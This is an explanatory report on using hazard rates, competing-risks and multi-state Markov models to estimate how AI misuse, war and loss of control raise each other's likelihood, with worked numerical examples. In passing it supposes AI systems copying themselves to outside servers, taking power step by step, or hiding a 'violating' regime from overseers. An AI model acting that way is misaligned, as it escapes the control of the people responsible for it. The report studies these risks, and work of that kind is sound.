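# Multi-state and conditional hazard models for AI failures that raise each other's likelihood

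## What is a hazard rate, and how does it describe the risk of an AI catastrophe?

Multi-state and conditional hazard models are statistical models in which the chance of an event per month or per year depends on what has already happened. Medical statisticians use them to follow patients between health, sickness and death, and insurers use them in similar ways. Advanced AI could lead to catastrophe in several ways, and in the study of AI risk these models address the worry that one kind of failure may leave the world less able to prevent another.

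A nuclear war that most people survive could still raise the risk of a later AI catastrophe. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such a war would set the world economy back a long way but would not kill close to everyone or wipe out most technological progress. The surviving powers would then be more fearful and hostile, have stronger reasons to rush for powerful AI, and put less effort into being careful or considering a pause. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) adds that cooperation between countries and AI laboratories may need a peaceful political climate, which a war between major powers, or even a worsening of relations, could end.

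The opposite effect is also possible. A commenter on the LessWrong essay replied that survivors might come to fear dangerous technology in general and handle AI with more caution. The essayist found this plausible after a catastrophe that looked like an accident, but less plausible after a nuclear war. Both positions are guesses, since nobody has seen a country build advanced AI in the aftermath of a great-power war. Some peacetime evidence shows how officials reason once they think in terms of war. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Pete Hegseth, the head of the US War Department, promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" and counted testing and evaluation among the barriers. A department memorandum quoted in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*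 tells officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Both statements concern military adoption of AI, and they are evidence of an attitude rather than measurements of a change in risk.

### Trigger events and catastrophe

A model of this problem has to distinguish a *catastrophe*, the irreversible end state whose probability it computes, from a *trigger event*, which is serious but survivable and changes the risk of what comes later. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar distinction in his book *The Precipice*. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses his term "existential risk factor" for an event or state of affairs that may not itself destroy humanity's long-term potential but makes such destruction more likely or weakens the response to it. Its example is a great-power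 war, which might push the combatants towards weapons of mass destruction or towards funding new and worse ones.

This report uses three *routes* to catastrophe. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do enormous harm. In war, AI helps to cause or worsen a conflict from which civilisation does not recover. In loss of control, AI systems act against the intentions of the people who built them, and humans permanently lose the ability to stop them. The mathematics does not depend on this division, and there are others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) uses four categories, one of which is an AI race that includes a military arms race. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen discuss a division into misuse, accidents and "structural" risks, meaning harm that AI does by reshaping the environment in which people and states act.

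Each route to catastrophe also has versions that the world survives. An attack with an AI-designed pathogen may kill many people before the outbreak ends. Engineers may catch an AI system that has copied itself to outside servers and shut it down. The word "war" therefore refers to a trigger event when the world recovers and to a route when it does not.

The line between the two is harder to draw than the definitions suggest. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for US regulation by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, runs into this difficulty. An AI takeover would probably happen in many steps, each giving the AI a little more power. One could date it from when a company's chief executive can no longer turn off the company's datacenter, or from when more than a billion people are dead. The earlier threshold is vaguer but more useful, because governments may have lost the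 power to intervene long before the later one. Events in a hazard model need dates, so the modeler must pick a threshold and keep to it.

### From a rate to a probability, and back

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an economic model of proposals to slow AI development, Gan (2026) applies the idea to an irreversible loss of human control. A small example uses a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year.

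Multiplying a 1 percent monthly chance by twelve gives 12 percent, which is slightly too high, because a catastrophe can happen in June only if none happened from January to May. If each month is a separate trial with a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it for all twelve is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or 88.6 percent, so the chance of catastrophe is 11.4 percent. Spreading the same 12 percent evenly over days instead of months gives 11.3 percent. As the steps get shorter, the product of the chances of getting through each one approaches exp(-0.12), and the chance of catastrophe approaches 1 - exp(-0.12), or about 11.3 percent.

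In general, let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t. The *cumulative hazard* H(t) is the hazard rate added up over the period from 0 to t, and the *survival probability* S(t), the chance that the event has not happened by time t, follows from it:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

S(t) = exp(-H(t))

The probability of catastrophe by time t is 1 - S(t), where S(t) is the probability of surviving to time t. Survival here means only that the irreversible event has not occurred, so a world in the middle of a terrible war still counts as having survived.

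A probability P can also be converted back to a cumulative hazard, which is -ln(1 - P), so 75 percent corresponds to -ln(0.25), or about 1.386. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which risk assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at that level over a year and a half of full-speed development. The organisation chose the number for the sake of example and says it is highly uncertain about how fast AI will advance and how hard it will be to control. A cumulative hazard of 1.386 is a hazard rate of about 0.077 a month if spread evenly over eighteen months, but only 0.014 a year if spread over a century. A probability is not very informative without a period, and many disagreements about "the risk from AI" may partly be about the period.

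Cumulative hazard and probability are nearly equal when both are small. For example, a cumulative hazard of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995 percent. They diverge as the hazard grows. A second period as dangerous as the one in the AI Futures Project's example would double the cumulative hazard to 2.77, but the probability of catastrophe would rise only from 75 to about 94 percent, because the second period adds risk only if the catastrophe hasn't already happened. A hazard rate is also not a probability, and it can exceed one. A constant hazard of 2 per year gives an 86 percent chance of the event within a year.

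The phrase "given that it has not happened yet" is easy to pass over. Suppose the hazard of catastrophe stays at 0.05 a year. Seen from today, the chance that catastrophe comes during the first year is 4.9 percent, and the chance that it comes during the twentieth is only 1.9 percent. The danger has not eased. The world has just a 39 percent chance of reaching the twentieth year at all, and anyone alive at its start faces 4.9 percent again. (Real hazards would hardly stay constant while AI systems grow more capable, but the formula for S(t) holds for any hazard that varies with time.)

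The same stated probability of catastrophe can imply different hazard rates over time. A person who says 75 percent may mean that the world faces a steady hazard, or that there is a 75 percent chance that controlling AI is so hard that disaster is nearly certain, and little danger otherwise. In the second case, each month without disaster is evidence that the danger is low, so the hazard rate, averaged over the person's uncertainty, falls over time. A reader of *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that converts Ord's estimates for the coming century into rates, replied that a model that ignores uncertainty about the rate will overstate how fast risk accumulates for a world that has survived so far.

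### Several routes at once

When there is more than one route to catastrophe, any of them could come first. Statisticians call this situation *competing risks*, and the standard examples are medical. *Understanding competing risks* (Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues, 2011) uses a trial of diabetes patients on dialysis. Of the 636 patients who received a placebo, 243 had a heart attack or stroke or died of a cardiac cause, and 129 died of something else first. The rest had neither event before observation stopped.

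Each competing risk has its own hazard rate, and these rates add up to a total hazard rate. Allignol and colleagues explain how the rates work together by describing a simulation. It first draws the time of the event using the total hazard rate, then picks which event occurred, with chances proportional to the separate hazard rates at that moment.

Suppose, then, that misuse has a hazard rate of 0.02 a year and loss of control a hazard rate of 0.03 a year, and that either one, when it happens, is a catastrophe. These are round numbers for easy arithmetic and estimate nothing. Over 20 years:

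| | Hazard rate per year | Cumulative hazard | Probability if it were the only route | Probability that it comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.02 | 0.4 | 33.0% | 25.3% |
| Loss of control | 0.03 | 0.6 | 45.1% | 37.9% |
| Both together | 0.05 | 1.0 | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The hazard rates add, and so do the cumulative hazards, but the stand-alone probabilities do not. The sum of 33.0 and 45.1 percent is 78.1 percent, about 15 points more than the true total. The excess is the probability that both catastrophes would happen within the 20 years if neither could prevent the other, which simple addition counts twice. The probabilities in the last column do add up to the total, because they divide it by which route came first, in the ratio of two to three.

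The AI Futures Project's proposal for a risk limit has the same structure, with companies in place of routes. It suggests capping existential risk at 1 percent per company per month. If three companies are each at the cap, their total hazard rate is 0.03 a month. Over eighteen months this accumulates to 0.54, which gives a 42 percent probability of an existential catastrophe, close to the 40 percent that the organisation thinks such a regime might achieve.

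Competition between routes also reduces the benefit of preventing any one of them. Misuse comes first in 25 percent of cases, but eliminating it would lower the total in the table by only 18 points, from 63.2 to 45.1 percent, because some of the worlds saved from misuse would later lose control of AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post finds the same effect with Ord's estimates, which give nuclear war a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing existential catastrophe in a hundred years. Removing nuclear war from the model lowers the total by only about 0.8 in a thousand.

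A safety measure can appear to backfire even when it lowers every hazard rate. Suppose a reform cuts the annual hazard rate for loss of control from 0.03 to 0.01 and the rate for misuse from 0.02 to 0.018. The total probability of catastrophe over 20 years falls to 42.9 percent, but the probability that misuse causes the catastrophe rises from 25.3 to 27.6 percent, because loss of control is now less likely to happen first. Allignol and colleagues warn that a treatment in a clinical trial can likewise lower two hazard rates and make one of the two outcomes more common. They recommend analysing every hazard rate, because looking only at how often each outcome occurs can mislead.

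### What "independent" means

Hazard rates for competing events always add up to the total, but the column of stand-alone probabilities requires a further assumption. The 45.1 percent probability for loss of control *as the only route* is correct only if its hazard rate would stay at 0.03 a year without the misuse route. We cannot check this from data when only the first event ever occurs. Allignol and colleagues make this point about models that give each patient a hidden time of death from each cause. Nobody observes the later of the two times, so the data do not in general show how the two depend on each other.

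Routes are independent here when no event on one of them, and no measure that removes one of them, changes the hazard rate of another. Two independent routes cannot both lead to catastrophe, unlike two independent coins, which can both land heads, because the first catastrophe ends the process. In the Effective Altruism Forum post, an "independent probability" is instead one that a person has judged for a single risk in isolation.

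An event can affect the likelihood of a later catastrophe only if the world survives it, because nothing follows a catastrophe. Such a trigger event changes the hazard rates afterwards, which a list with one probability for each route cannot show. In this example, the hazard rate for loss of control is still 0.03 a year, misuse is ignored, and a survivable war would permanently double the rate to 0.06 (again an invented number). Without a war, the probability of catastrophe over 20 years is 45.1 percent. If the war comes after 18 years, the cumulative hazard is 18 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.66, and the probability is 48.3 percent. If the war comes after 2 years, the cumulative hazard is 1.14 and the probability is 68.0 percent.

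Even an accurate probability of the war is not enough to distinguish these cases, or to determine whether war would double the hazard rate or leave it unchanged. Preventing the war would make loss of control less likely only if war raises the rate. Because nobody knows whether or when a war will come, the calculation has to average over all the possible dates. The simplest model that does so has three states: the world before the war, the world after it, and catastrophe.

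## How does a multi-state model represent a world made more dangerous by a first failure?

Medical statisticians have for decades used a three-state model of this kind, called the *illness-death model*. A person starts out healthy and may die with or without first falling ill. The model treats illness as a separate state because falling ill changes the hazard rate of death. *Tutorial in biostatistics* (Putter, Fiocco and Geskus, 2007) gives the example of HIV infection. In many infected people, the virus at some point switches to a form known as SI. The switch itself is survivable, but afterwards the patient's outlook is much worse and AIDS is more likely to follow.

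The same three boxes can describe the world:

| State | In medicine | Here | Where the world can go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Healthy | No trigger event has happened, or its effects have passed | Elevated, catastrophe |
| Elevated | Ill | A trigger event has happened and the world is more dangerous | Catastrophe, and baseline if recovery is possible |
| Catastrophe | Dead | The irreversible end state | Nowhere |

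Baseline and elevated are survivable states. Catastrophe is an *absorbing state*, one that the world cannot leave. Each possible move between states has a *transition rate*, the hazard rate of that move.

The second state need not be worse than the first. Putter and colleagues' main example uses the records of 2,204 bone marrow transplant patients, and its "illness" state is actually an improvement, in which the patient's platelet count has returned to normal. This happened in 1,169 cases. Someone who expects a war to make the survivors more careful with AI can use the same model with a hazard multiplier below 1, though the name "elevated" would no longer suit the second state.

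In the running example, the baseline state has a trigger event rate of a = 0.02 a year and a catastrophe rate of h0 = 0.005 a year. The trigger event moves the world to the elevated state, where the catastrophe rate is h1 = 0.03 a year, a hazard multiplier of six. These numbers are not estimates; they were chosen to keep the arithmetic clear.

### The transition matrix

A modeler collects the rates in a square table, the *transition matrix* Q, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

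| From | To baseline | To elevated | To catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | -(a + h0) = -0.025 | a = 0.02 | h0 = 0.005 |
| Elevated | 0 | -h1 = -0.03 | h1 = 0.03 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the rate matrix in *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, the forum post on Toby Ord's estimates, each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state. Every row therefore adds up to zero, which keeps the probabilities of all the states adding up to one. The negative entries puzzled one reader because a hazard rate can't be negative, but they are not hazard rates themselves. The row for catastrophe contains only zeros because the model has no transitions out of that state.

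A row also describes a wait followed by a jump. According to the lecture notes *Section 18 Forward and backward equations*, the time until the process leaves a state has an exponential distribution with the total exit rate, and the process then jumps to each destination with a probability equal to that destination's share of the total rate. In the example, the world stays in the baseline for 40 years on average (1/0.025), then moves to the elevated state with probability 80 percent or straight to catastrophe with probability 20 percent.

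To turn rates into probabilities, let P(t) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of being in state j at time t for a world that was in state i at time 0. It obeys the *forward equations*:

P'(t) = P(t)Q, with P(0) = I

Here P'(t) is the rate at which the probabilities change, and I is the identity matrix, which means that the world is in its starting state at time zero. The probability of being in a state grows as probability flows in from other states and shrinks as it flows out. For the elevated state, the inflow is 0.02 times the probability of being in the baseline state, and the outflow is 0.03 times the probability of being in the elevated state.

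It helps to do this first in steps of a year. A world that starts in the baseline has, after one year, a 97.5 percent chance of still being there, a 2 percent chance of being in the elevated state and a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe. In the second year, catastrophe gains another 0.4875 points from the baseline and 0.06 points from the elevated state (3 percent of 2 percent), which brings it to about 1.05 percent. Twenty such steps give 16.2 percent. Shorter steps are more accurate, and as they shrink towards zero the result approaches

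P(t) = exp(Qt) = I + Qt + (Qt)²/2 + (Qt)³/6 + ...

The notes *Matrix exponentials* introduce this by analogy with a single number. The equation p'(t) = qp(t) with p(0) = 1 has the solution exp(qt), and the matrix version has the same form. (The exponential of a matrix is the sum of the series above, which is different from taking the exponential of each entry separately. Standard software computes it.) For the example, exp(20Q) is:

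| Starting state | Baseline after 20 years | Elevated after 20 years | Catastrophe by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60.7% | 23.1% | 16.3% |
| Elevated | 0% | 54.9% | 45.1% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 0% | 100% |

### Where the 16.3 percent comes from

With only three states and no way back, the answer also follows from a short derivation without matrices. A world can reach year T without catastrophe in two ways. It may stay in the baseline throughout, which has probability exp(-(a + h0)T). Or the trigger event may happen at some time s, after which the world survives the remaining T - s years at the higher hazard rate. The trigger event happens in a short interval ds around time s with probability a exp(-(a + h0)s) ds, and the world then survives to T with probability exp(-h1(T - s)). Adding this up over every possible date s from 0 to T, and including the worlds that never left the baseline,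 gives the survival probability:

S(T) = exp(-(a + h0)T) + [a/(a + h0 - h1)] × [exp(-h1 T) - exp(-(a + h0)T)]

With the example's numbers, the first term is exp(-0.5), or 0.607. The fraction is 0.02/(-0.005) = -4, and it multiplies exp(-0.6) - exp(-0.5) = -0.0577, so the second term is 0.231. Survival has probability 0.837 and catastrophe 16.3 percent. (If a + h0 happens to equal h1, the fraction has a zero underneath, and the second term becomes aT exp(-h1 T).)

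If the trigger event could not happen, the hazard rate would stay at 0.005 per year and the probability of catastrophe over 20 years would be 1 - exp(-0.1), or 9.5 percent. The probability is higher when the trigger can happen because the hazard rate may then be six times as high for part of the period.

The trigger event happens within the 20 years in 31.5 percent of cases. Of the 16.3 percent chance of catastrophe, 8.4 points, or just over half, come from catastrophes that follow a trigger event, and 7.9 points come from catastrophes that strike directly from the baseline. The direct share has fallen from 9.5 to 7.9 points, even though its hazard rate is unchanged, because the trigger event sometimes happens first.

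### Recovery

Wars end, and governments can rebuild treaties and safety institutes, so the damage that the model has so far treated as permanent may be reversible. Adding a *recovery rate* r to the cell for moves from elevated to baseline allows for this. With r = 0.2 a year, the second row of Q becomes 0.2, -0.23, 0.03. Recovery would take five years on average if catastrophe never came first. Because it can, the mean stay in the elevated state is 1/0.23, or about 4.3 years, and 13 percent of stays end in catastrophe (0.03/0.23).

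The earlier derivation no longer works, because a world may now enter and leave the elevated state several times. The forward equations still apply. They give, to the digits shown,

S(t) = 1.0085 exp(-0.00706t) - 0.0085 exp(-0.248t)

and the probability of catastrophe over 20 years is 12.4 percent. The second term fades within a few years, and from then on a world that moves back and forth between the two states has nearly the same survival curve as one with a constant hazard rate of about 0.0071 a year, against 0.005 with no trigger events at all.

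How much recovery helps depends on its speed:

| Recovery | Probability of catastrophe over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Never | 16.3% |
| 20 years on average | 14.7% |
| 5 years on average | 12.4% |
| 1 year on average | 10.3% |
| No trigger events | 9.5% |

Halving the rate of trigger events but leaving their damage permanent would instead lower the total to 13.1 percent. In this example, a world that recovers in five years on average is slightly safer than one that has half as many trigger events but never recovers. Other numbers could reverse the ranking, but the comparison requires a model with a recovery rate.

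### Three kinds of trigger event

A model with only one elevated-risk state is crude if the trigger could be a misuse event, a war or an alignment incident. A war could make governments rush, while a misuse event might lead them to lock down access to AI models, and the two together could have effects that neither has alone. The direct extension is to give each combination of events its own state. Each of the three events has either happened or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 survivable states, plus catastrophe as a ninth.

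| State | Misuse event | War | Alignment incident | States that one more trigger event leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | No | No | M, W, A |
| M | Yes | No | No | MW, MA |
| W | No | Yes | No | MW, WA |
| A | No | No | Yes | MA, WA |
| MW | Yes | Yes | No | MWA |
| MA | Yes | No | Yes | MWA |
| WA | No | Yes | Yes | MWA |
| MWA | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Each of the eight states also has its own transition rate to catastrophe, which is a ninth state. Q becomes a nine-by-nine matrix, but the forward equations and the solution exp(Qt) keep the same form.

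The larger model can represent one trigger event changing the rate of another, which the small one cannot. The rate from W to WA is the hazard rate of an alignment incident after a war, and the rate from the baseline to A is the hazard rate without one. If war weakens safety practice, the first rate is higher, and a war then makes both catastrophe and further trigger events more likely. The larger model needs 20 transition rates without recovery and 32 with it.

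If all seven elevated states had the same hazard rate of catastrophe and no recovery, a modeler could merge them without error into the three-state model, with the rate a equal to the sum of the three trigger rates in the baseline. Keeping the states separate is worthwhile only if the modeler believes that the kinds of trigger event differ in their effects or influence each other.

A "yes" in the table could mean that the event has happened at some time or that its effects continue. If the model allows recovery, "yes" has to mean that the effects continue, because a world that returns from W to the baseline is in the same state as a world that never had a war.

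The combined states also omit the order of events. A war that breaks out after an alignment incident may differ from an alignment incident in the middle of a war, but MWA and WA do not show which came first. Putter and colleagues face the same problem in breast cancer, where the risk of death after both a local recurrence and a distant metastasis may depend on which the doctors found first. They split the combined state in two, one for each order. Splitting every combination in the AI example by order raises the number of survivable states from 8 to 16.

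### What the state leaves out

The models so far rest on the *Markov property*, the assumption that future transitions depend only on the present state, not on how or when the world reached it. Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, illustrate this with a trial of 1,022 heart-failure patients, who went back into hospital 3,016 times in total, one of them 27 times. In a model whose states are home, hospital and death, a patient who has just come home for the tenth time has the same hazard of returning to hospital as one who has just come home for the first. This is often untrue of real data. Their remedy is to give the first stay at home, the second and so on separate states, which makes the Markov property more plausible but needs enough patients making each transition.

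The running example with recovery has the same weakness. A world that has recovered from five wars returns to the baseline state, with the same hazard rate of 0.005 as a world that has had none. A modeler who doubts this can add a "recovered" state with its own hazard rate. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) does so for a single AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. Its continuous-time chain separates "recovered" from "safe", and also has states for an agent that is compromised, detected or contained, and an absorbing catastrophic state. Modelers can use it to assess whether a safeguard lowers the probability of reaching the catastrophic state by a chosen date.

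Adding states cannot easily capture how long the world has been in its current state. With constant rates, the remaining length of a war has the same distribution in its tenth year as on its first day, and the hazard of catastrophe is also the same. A *semi-Markov* model instead lets transition rates depend on the time since the world entered its current state. Putter and colleagues describe the difference as a choice of clocks. In the "clock forward" approach, time runs from when a patient entered the initial state, such as the date of surgery, and keeps running through every later event. In the "clock reset" approach, the clock returns to zero at each change of state.

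*Multi-State Models for Interval Censored Data with Competing Risk* (Wei, 2015) uses a semi-Markov model to follow elderly nuns as they move between intact cognition, mild impairment and more serious impairment before dementia or death. The waiting time in the intact state has a constant hazard rate. In the impaired states it has a Weibull distribution, whose hazard rate can rise or fall with the length of the stay. Wei argues that the waiting time carries information about how the illness progresses, and that a semi-Markov model assumes less but is more complex.

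Researchers with patient data can check whether they need the more complex model. *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* describes one test, which adds the date of arrival in the current state as an explanatory variable. If that date predicts what happens next, the Markov property fails. No one can run this test on AI catastrophes, so researchers have to choose between the two kinds of model by argument.

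### Do existential risks have a memory?

The forum post on Ord's estimates argues that the Markov property is not a problem because "Every X-Risk that I can think of is memoryless." It considers one exception, that a long period of 3°C warming might raise other risks more than a brief one, but predicts that the effect would be very minor.

The model that the post actually builds gives the claim little to do. Each of Ord's eleven risks, from asteroids to unaligned AI, leads out of a single survivable state to an absorbing state of its own. The total probability of existential catastrophe over the century comes to 17.8 percent. This is one minus the product of the chances of avoiding each risk, and it does not depend on when in the century each risk is greatest. The timing affects only other results, such as an expected 194 years until catastrophe, for which the author also had to assume that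 the rate for AI stops growing after a hundred years and the rate for climate change drops to zero. (The post's table has the AI rate doubling every five years. Its printed starting value gives Ord's one in ten only if the rate doubles every ten years, and the 194 years fit that reading as well.)

A model with one survivable state is always Markov, because there are no earlier states that could affect the current risks. Putter and colleagues make this point about competing-risks models in general. History could matter only with the "elevated states" that the post proposes as an extension but does not build, such as a warmer world in which nuclear war is more likely. The post takes the idea of an elevated state from the illness-death model, and notes that the Markov property is a known flaw of that model, because patients who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die.

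A long war is a harder test than warming. Early on, the institutions that keep AI development safe may still work. Inspectors have their jobs, laboratories still talk to one another, and emergency exemptions from testing are new and few. If the war drags on, people leave, agreements lapse and exemptions become routine. In the running example, suppose the trigger event is a war and the recovery rate is still 0.2. Suppose also that the hazard rate of catastrophe starts at zero when the war begins and rises by 0.006 each year of the war, instead of staying constant at 0.03. This is one of the Weibull shapes that Wei uses. The slope is invented, like the other numbers, but it makes the comparison fair because wars last five years on average and the cumulative hazard per war, averaged over wars of all lengths, is 0.15 under either assumption.

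| Length of the war | Chance of catastrophe during it, constant hazard rate | Chance of catastrophe during it, rising hazard rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 7.2% |
| 10 years | 25.9% | 25.9% |
| 15 years | 36.2% | 49.1% |

Over 20 years, the total probability of catastrophe falls from 12.4 to about 11.3 percent, because most wars in the example are short and a rising hazard rate leaves them relatively safe. This drop of about one point is more than a third of what the wars add to the 9.5 percent, though it may look minor next to the uncertainty in the inputs. The effect on a particular war is much larger. In its tenth year, the hazard rate is about twice the constant 0.03 and still growing, so ending the war then is worth far more than the Markov model implies, while ending a war in its first months is worth less.

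The opposite pattern is also possible. The first panicked months might be the most dangerous, with governments later learning to manage AI under wartime conditions. Both patterns involve memory, because the hazard depends on how long the war has lasted. The post's claim is therefore safe for the model it presents but a poor guide to models of trigger events, where the duration of the damage could easily matter. The post mentions a partial remedy, since more general chains seem to handle memory with additional states. A modeler could split the war into an early and a late state with different hazard rates and keep the Markov property.

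### A chain of collapses

Sasha Cooper's *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* uses additional states in this way. It models how much each event that destroys much of civilisation without killing everyone lowers humanity's chance of eventually settling other star systems. Cooper calls these events catastrophes, but here they count as trigger events because the world survives them. The models are *discrete-time* Markov chains, which move in steps and have a probability for each move instead of a rate. This usually makes little difference, as the yearly steps in the running example show (16.2 percent against 16.3).

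The simplest version has seven states. After a collapse, people may struggle for survival, return to preindustrial life, industrialise again, and reach a "time of perils" in which they have weapons that could cause another collapse. From there they may spread to other planets and then to other stars. The two absorbing states are extinction and interstellar civilisation, which Cooper treats as permanently safe. The running example has no safe absorbing state, so catastrophe would become certain if it ran for long enough. In Cooper's chain, the question is which of the two absorbing states a civilisation reaches.

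This first version assumes that a civilisation's prospects at a given level of technology are the same however many collapses came before. Cooper thinks this misses something important, because each civilisation uses up the resources that are easiest to get. The first to rebuild might still have coal, while later ones might run short of phosphorus for fertiliser. Survivors might also be more cautious about dangerous technology, which would improve their prospects. Cooper's second version therefore counts the collapses, just as Schmeller and colleagues count hospital stays. "Industrial after one collapse" and "industrial after two collapses" become different states with different prospects. The chain still has the Markov property, because the number of past collapses is part of its present state.

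Cooper acknowledges that a count gives only part of the relevant information. The chain does not record how long earlier industrial ages lasted or how much time passed between them. A civilisation that rises after 10,000 years might find regrown forests and less carbon dioxide in the air than one that rises after 500. The models also leave out most of what would matter for AI, such as whether safety research had gone well.

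In Cooper's third version, which divides the time of perils into years of progress, a setback can add risk without raising any hazard rate. If the annual risk of collapse during the time of perils is 0.2 percent, an economic depression that delays progress by ten years prolongs the danger by ten years and adds about 2 percentage points to the chance of a collapse before humanity reaches other planets. If a collapse lowers the chance of long-run success by a fifth, the depression lowers the future's expected value by about 0.4 percent. Cooper offers these numbers only as a rough indication of scale, and presents all three models as structures whose probabilities have yet to be estimated.

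### Chains for failing AI components

Others have applied similar models to AI systems in ordinary use. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, objects that safety research mostly tests AI models one at a time, although a failure in one part of a business process can make failures elsewhere more likely. The paper describes an imaginary delivery company that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. Each stage can be working, in minor failure or in major failure, and a bad forecast can change the chances of failure in the warehouse. In this example, replacing people with AI makes minor failures rarer but adds a new but unlikely way for a major one to occur.

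Perrier then simulated the chain with no AI, with AI in part of the process and with AI throughout. The probability of a loss above a chosen threshold rose from 4 to 6 to 11 percent, and the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases rose from 130 to 166 to 211 units. A second simulation used a different threshold and linked the stages with a *copula*, a function that ties separate probability distributions together. In this simulation, using AI throughout cut the probability of exceeding the threshold from 17 to 5 percent, but the average loss in the worst 5 percent of cases still rose, from 50 to 63. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers the average loss while making extreme losses worse, but in the first simulation the average loss rose from 39.6 to 43.9. All the inputs are assumptions, so neither simulation is evidence about real AI systems. The example also has no absorbing state,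 because the company starts afresh every day.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is closer to the running example. In part of its model, an AI agent switches back and forth between a benign and a violating regime at fixed rates, and each regime has its own hazard rate for an irreversible catastrophe. This is the three-state model with recovery, applied to one agent instead of the whole world. The regime is hidden, so an overseer has to infer whether the agent is behaving as intended.

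The same difficulty can arise for the world as a whole, because an alignment incident, unlike a war, may go unnoticed. An observer would then know only that catastrophe has not happened yet. With the example's rates and a recovery rate of 0.2, that observer should put the chance that the world is in the elevated state at year 20 at about 8 percent.

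## When is the total risk greater than the sum of the separate risks?

Writers on AI risk often claim that dangers compound. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) says that interactions between components "often produce effects greater than the sum of individual parts", so it has assessors examine an AI system's features in pairs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) argues that many smaller harms could accumulate into an existential catastrophe, and calls for new methods to calculate how they combine and amplify one another. A multi-state model is one such method, but a modeler must first decide what to compare the total risk with.

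### Two benchmarks

Suppose two routes have stand-alone probabilities p and q. If they are independent, the world avoids catastrophe with probability (1 - p)(1 - q), so the total risk is

1 - (1 - p)(1 - q) = p + q - pq

If the two risks are independent, the total risk is p + q − pq, which is always less than the plain sum p + q because pq is positive. In the earlier example with misuse and loss of control, the independent total was 63.2 percent and the plain sum was 78.1 percent. The difference is much smaller for small risks, since two independent risks of 1 percent give a total of 1.99 percent, compared with a plain sum of 2 percent.

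When AI failures raise each other's likelihood, the total risk can be greater than if they were independent but still less than the sum of the separate risks. The total is superadditive only if it exceeds that sum. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that AI poses several credible and independent catastrophic risks, which makes catastrophe more likely and racing less attractive. This argument works even if the risks don't raise each other's likelihood and the total doesn't exceed the sum, because a second independent risk always raises the total, though by less than its stand-alone probability.

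The running example can show all three quantities if we divide its baseline hazard rate of 0.005 a year between two routes. Let loss of control have a rate of 0.004 and irreversible war a rate of 0.001. Survivable wars are the trigger event, at a = 0.02 a year, and after one of them the rate for loss of control is 0.029. The total hazard rate in the elevated state is then 0.03, as before. (The division is invented, like the rates themselves.) Over 20 years:

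| | Loss of control | War | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each route as the only one | 7.7% | 2.0% | 9.7% (plain sum) |
| Both routes, no coupling | 7.6% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| Both routes, with coupling | 14.4% | 1.9% | 16.3% |

In the lower two rows, each route's figure is the probability that it comes first, and these probabilities add up to the total even with coupling. The total is superadditive only compared with the top row, where each route's probability is estimated as if the other route did not exist. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point about expected losses. Expected losses in different domains add up however strongly the domains depend on each other, provided that no loss is counted twice. But each loss has to be estimated with the interactions included, because they may change it. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that the probability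 of a particular catastrophe is a different quantity from expected loss.

An expert who estimates the chance of losing control of AI in the actual world, wars included, is estimating something like the 14.4 percent. Anyone combining expert estimates who raised that figure again to allow for war would count the coupling twice.

### Why coupling hardly shows in a single year

The exact formula for the running example is awkward to read, but an approximation for short periods shows what drives the result. Let p₀(t) and p₁(t) be the probabilities of being in the baseline and elevated states at time t. The probability of catastrophe grows at the rate

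P'(t) = h0 p₀(t) + h1 p₁(t)

At time zero the world is certainly in the baseline, so this rate is h0. Right after that, p₀ falls at the rate a + h0 and p₁ rises at the rate a. The growth rate itself therefore changes at the rate -h0(a + h0) + h1 a, which is a(h1 - h0) - h0². Keeping the terms up to the square of the period T gives

P(T) ≈ h0 T - [h0² - a(h1 - h0)] T²/2

Without coupling, h1 equals h0 and the expression reduces to h0 T - h0² T²/2, the first two terms of the series for 1 - exp(-h0 T). Coupling adds the term a(h1 - h0)T²/2, because a trigger event happens within the period with a probability of about aT, comes halfway through on average, and raises the hazard by h1 - h0 for the remaining T/2.

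| Period | No coupling | With coupling | Added by coupling | Approximate coupling term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 3.0% | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| 10 years | 4.9% | 6.9% | 2.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 years | 9.5% | 16.3% | 6.7 points | 10.0 points |

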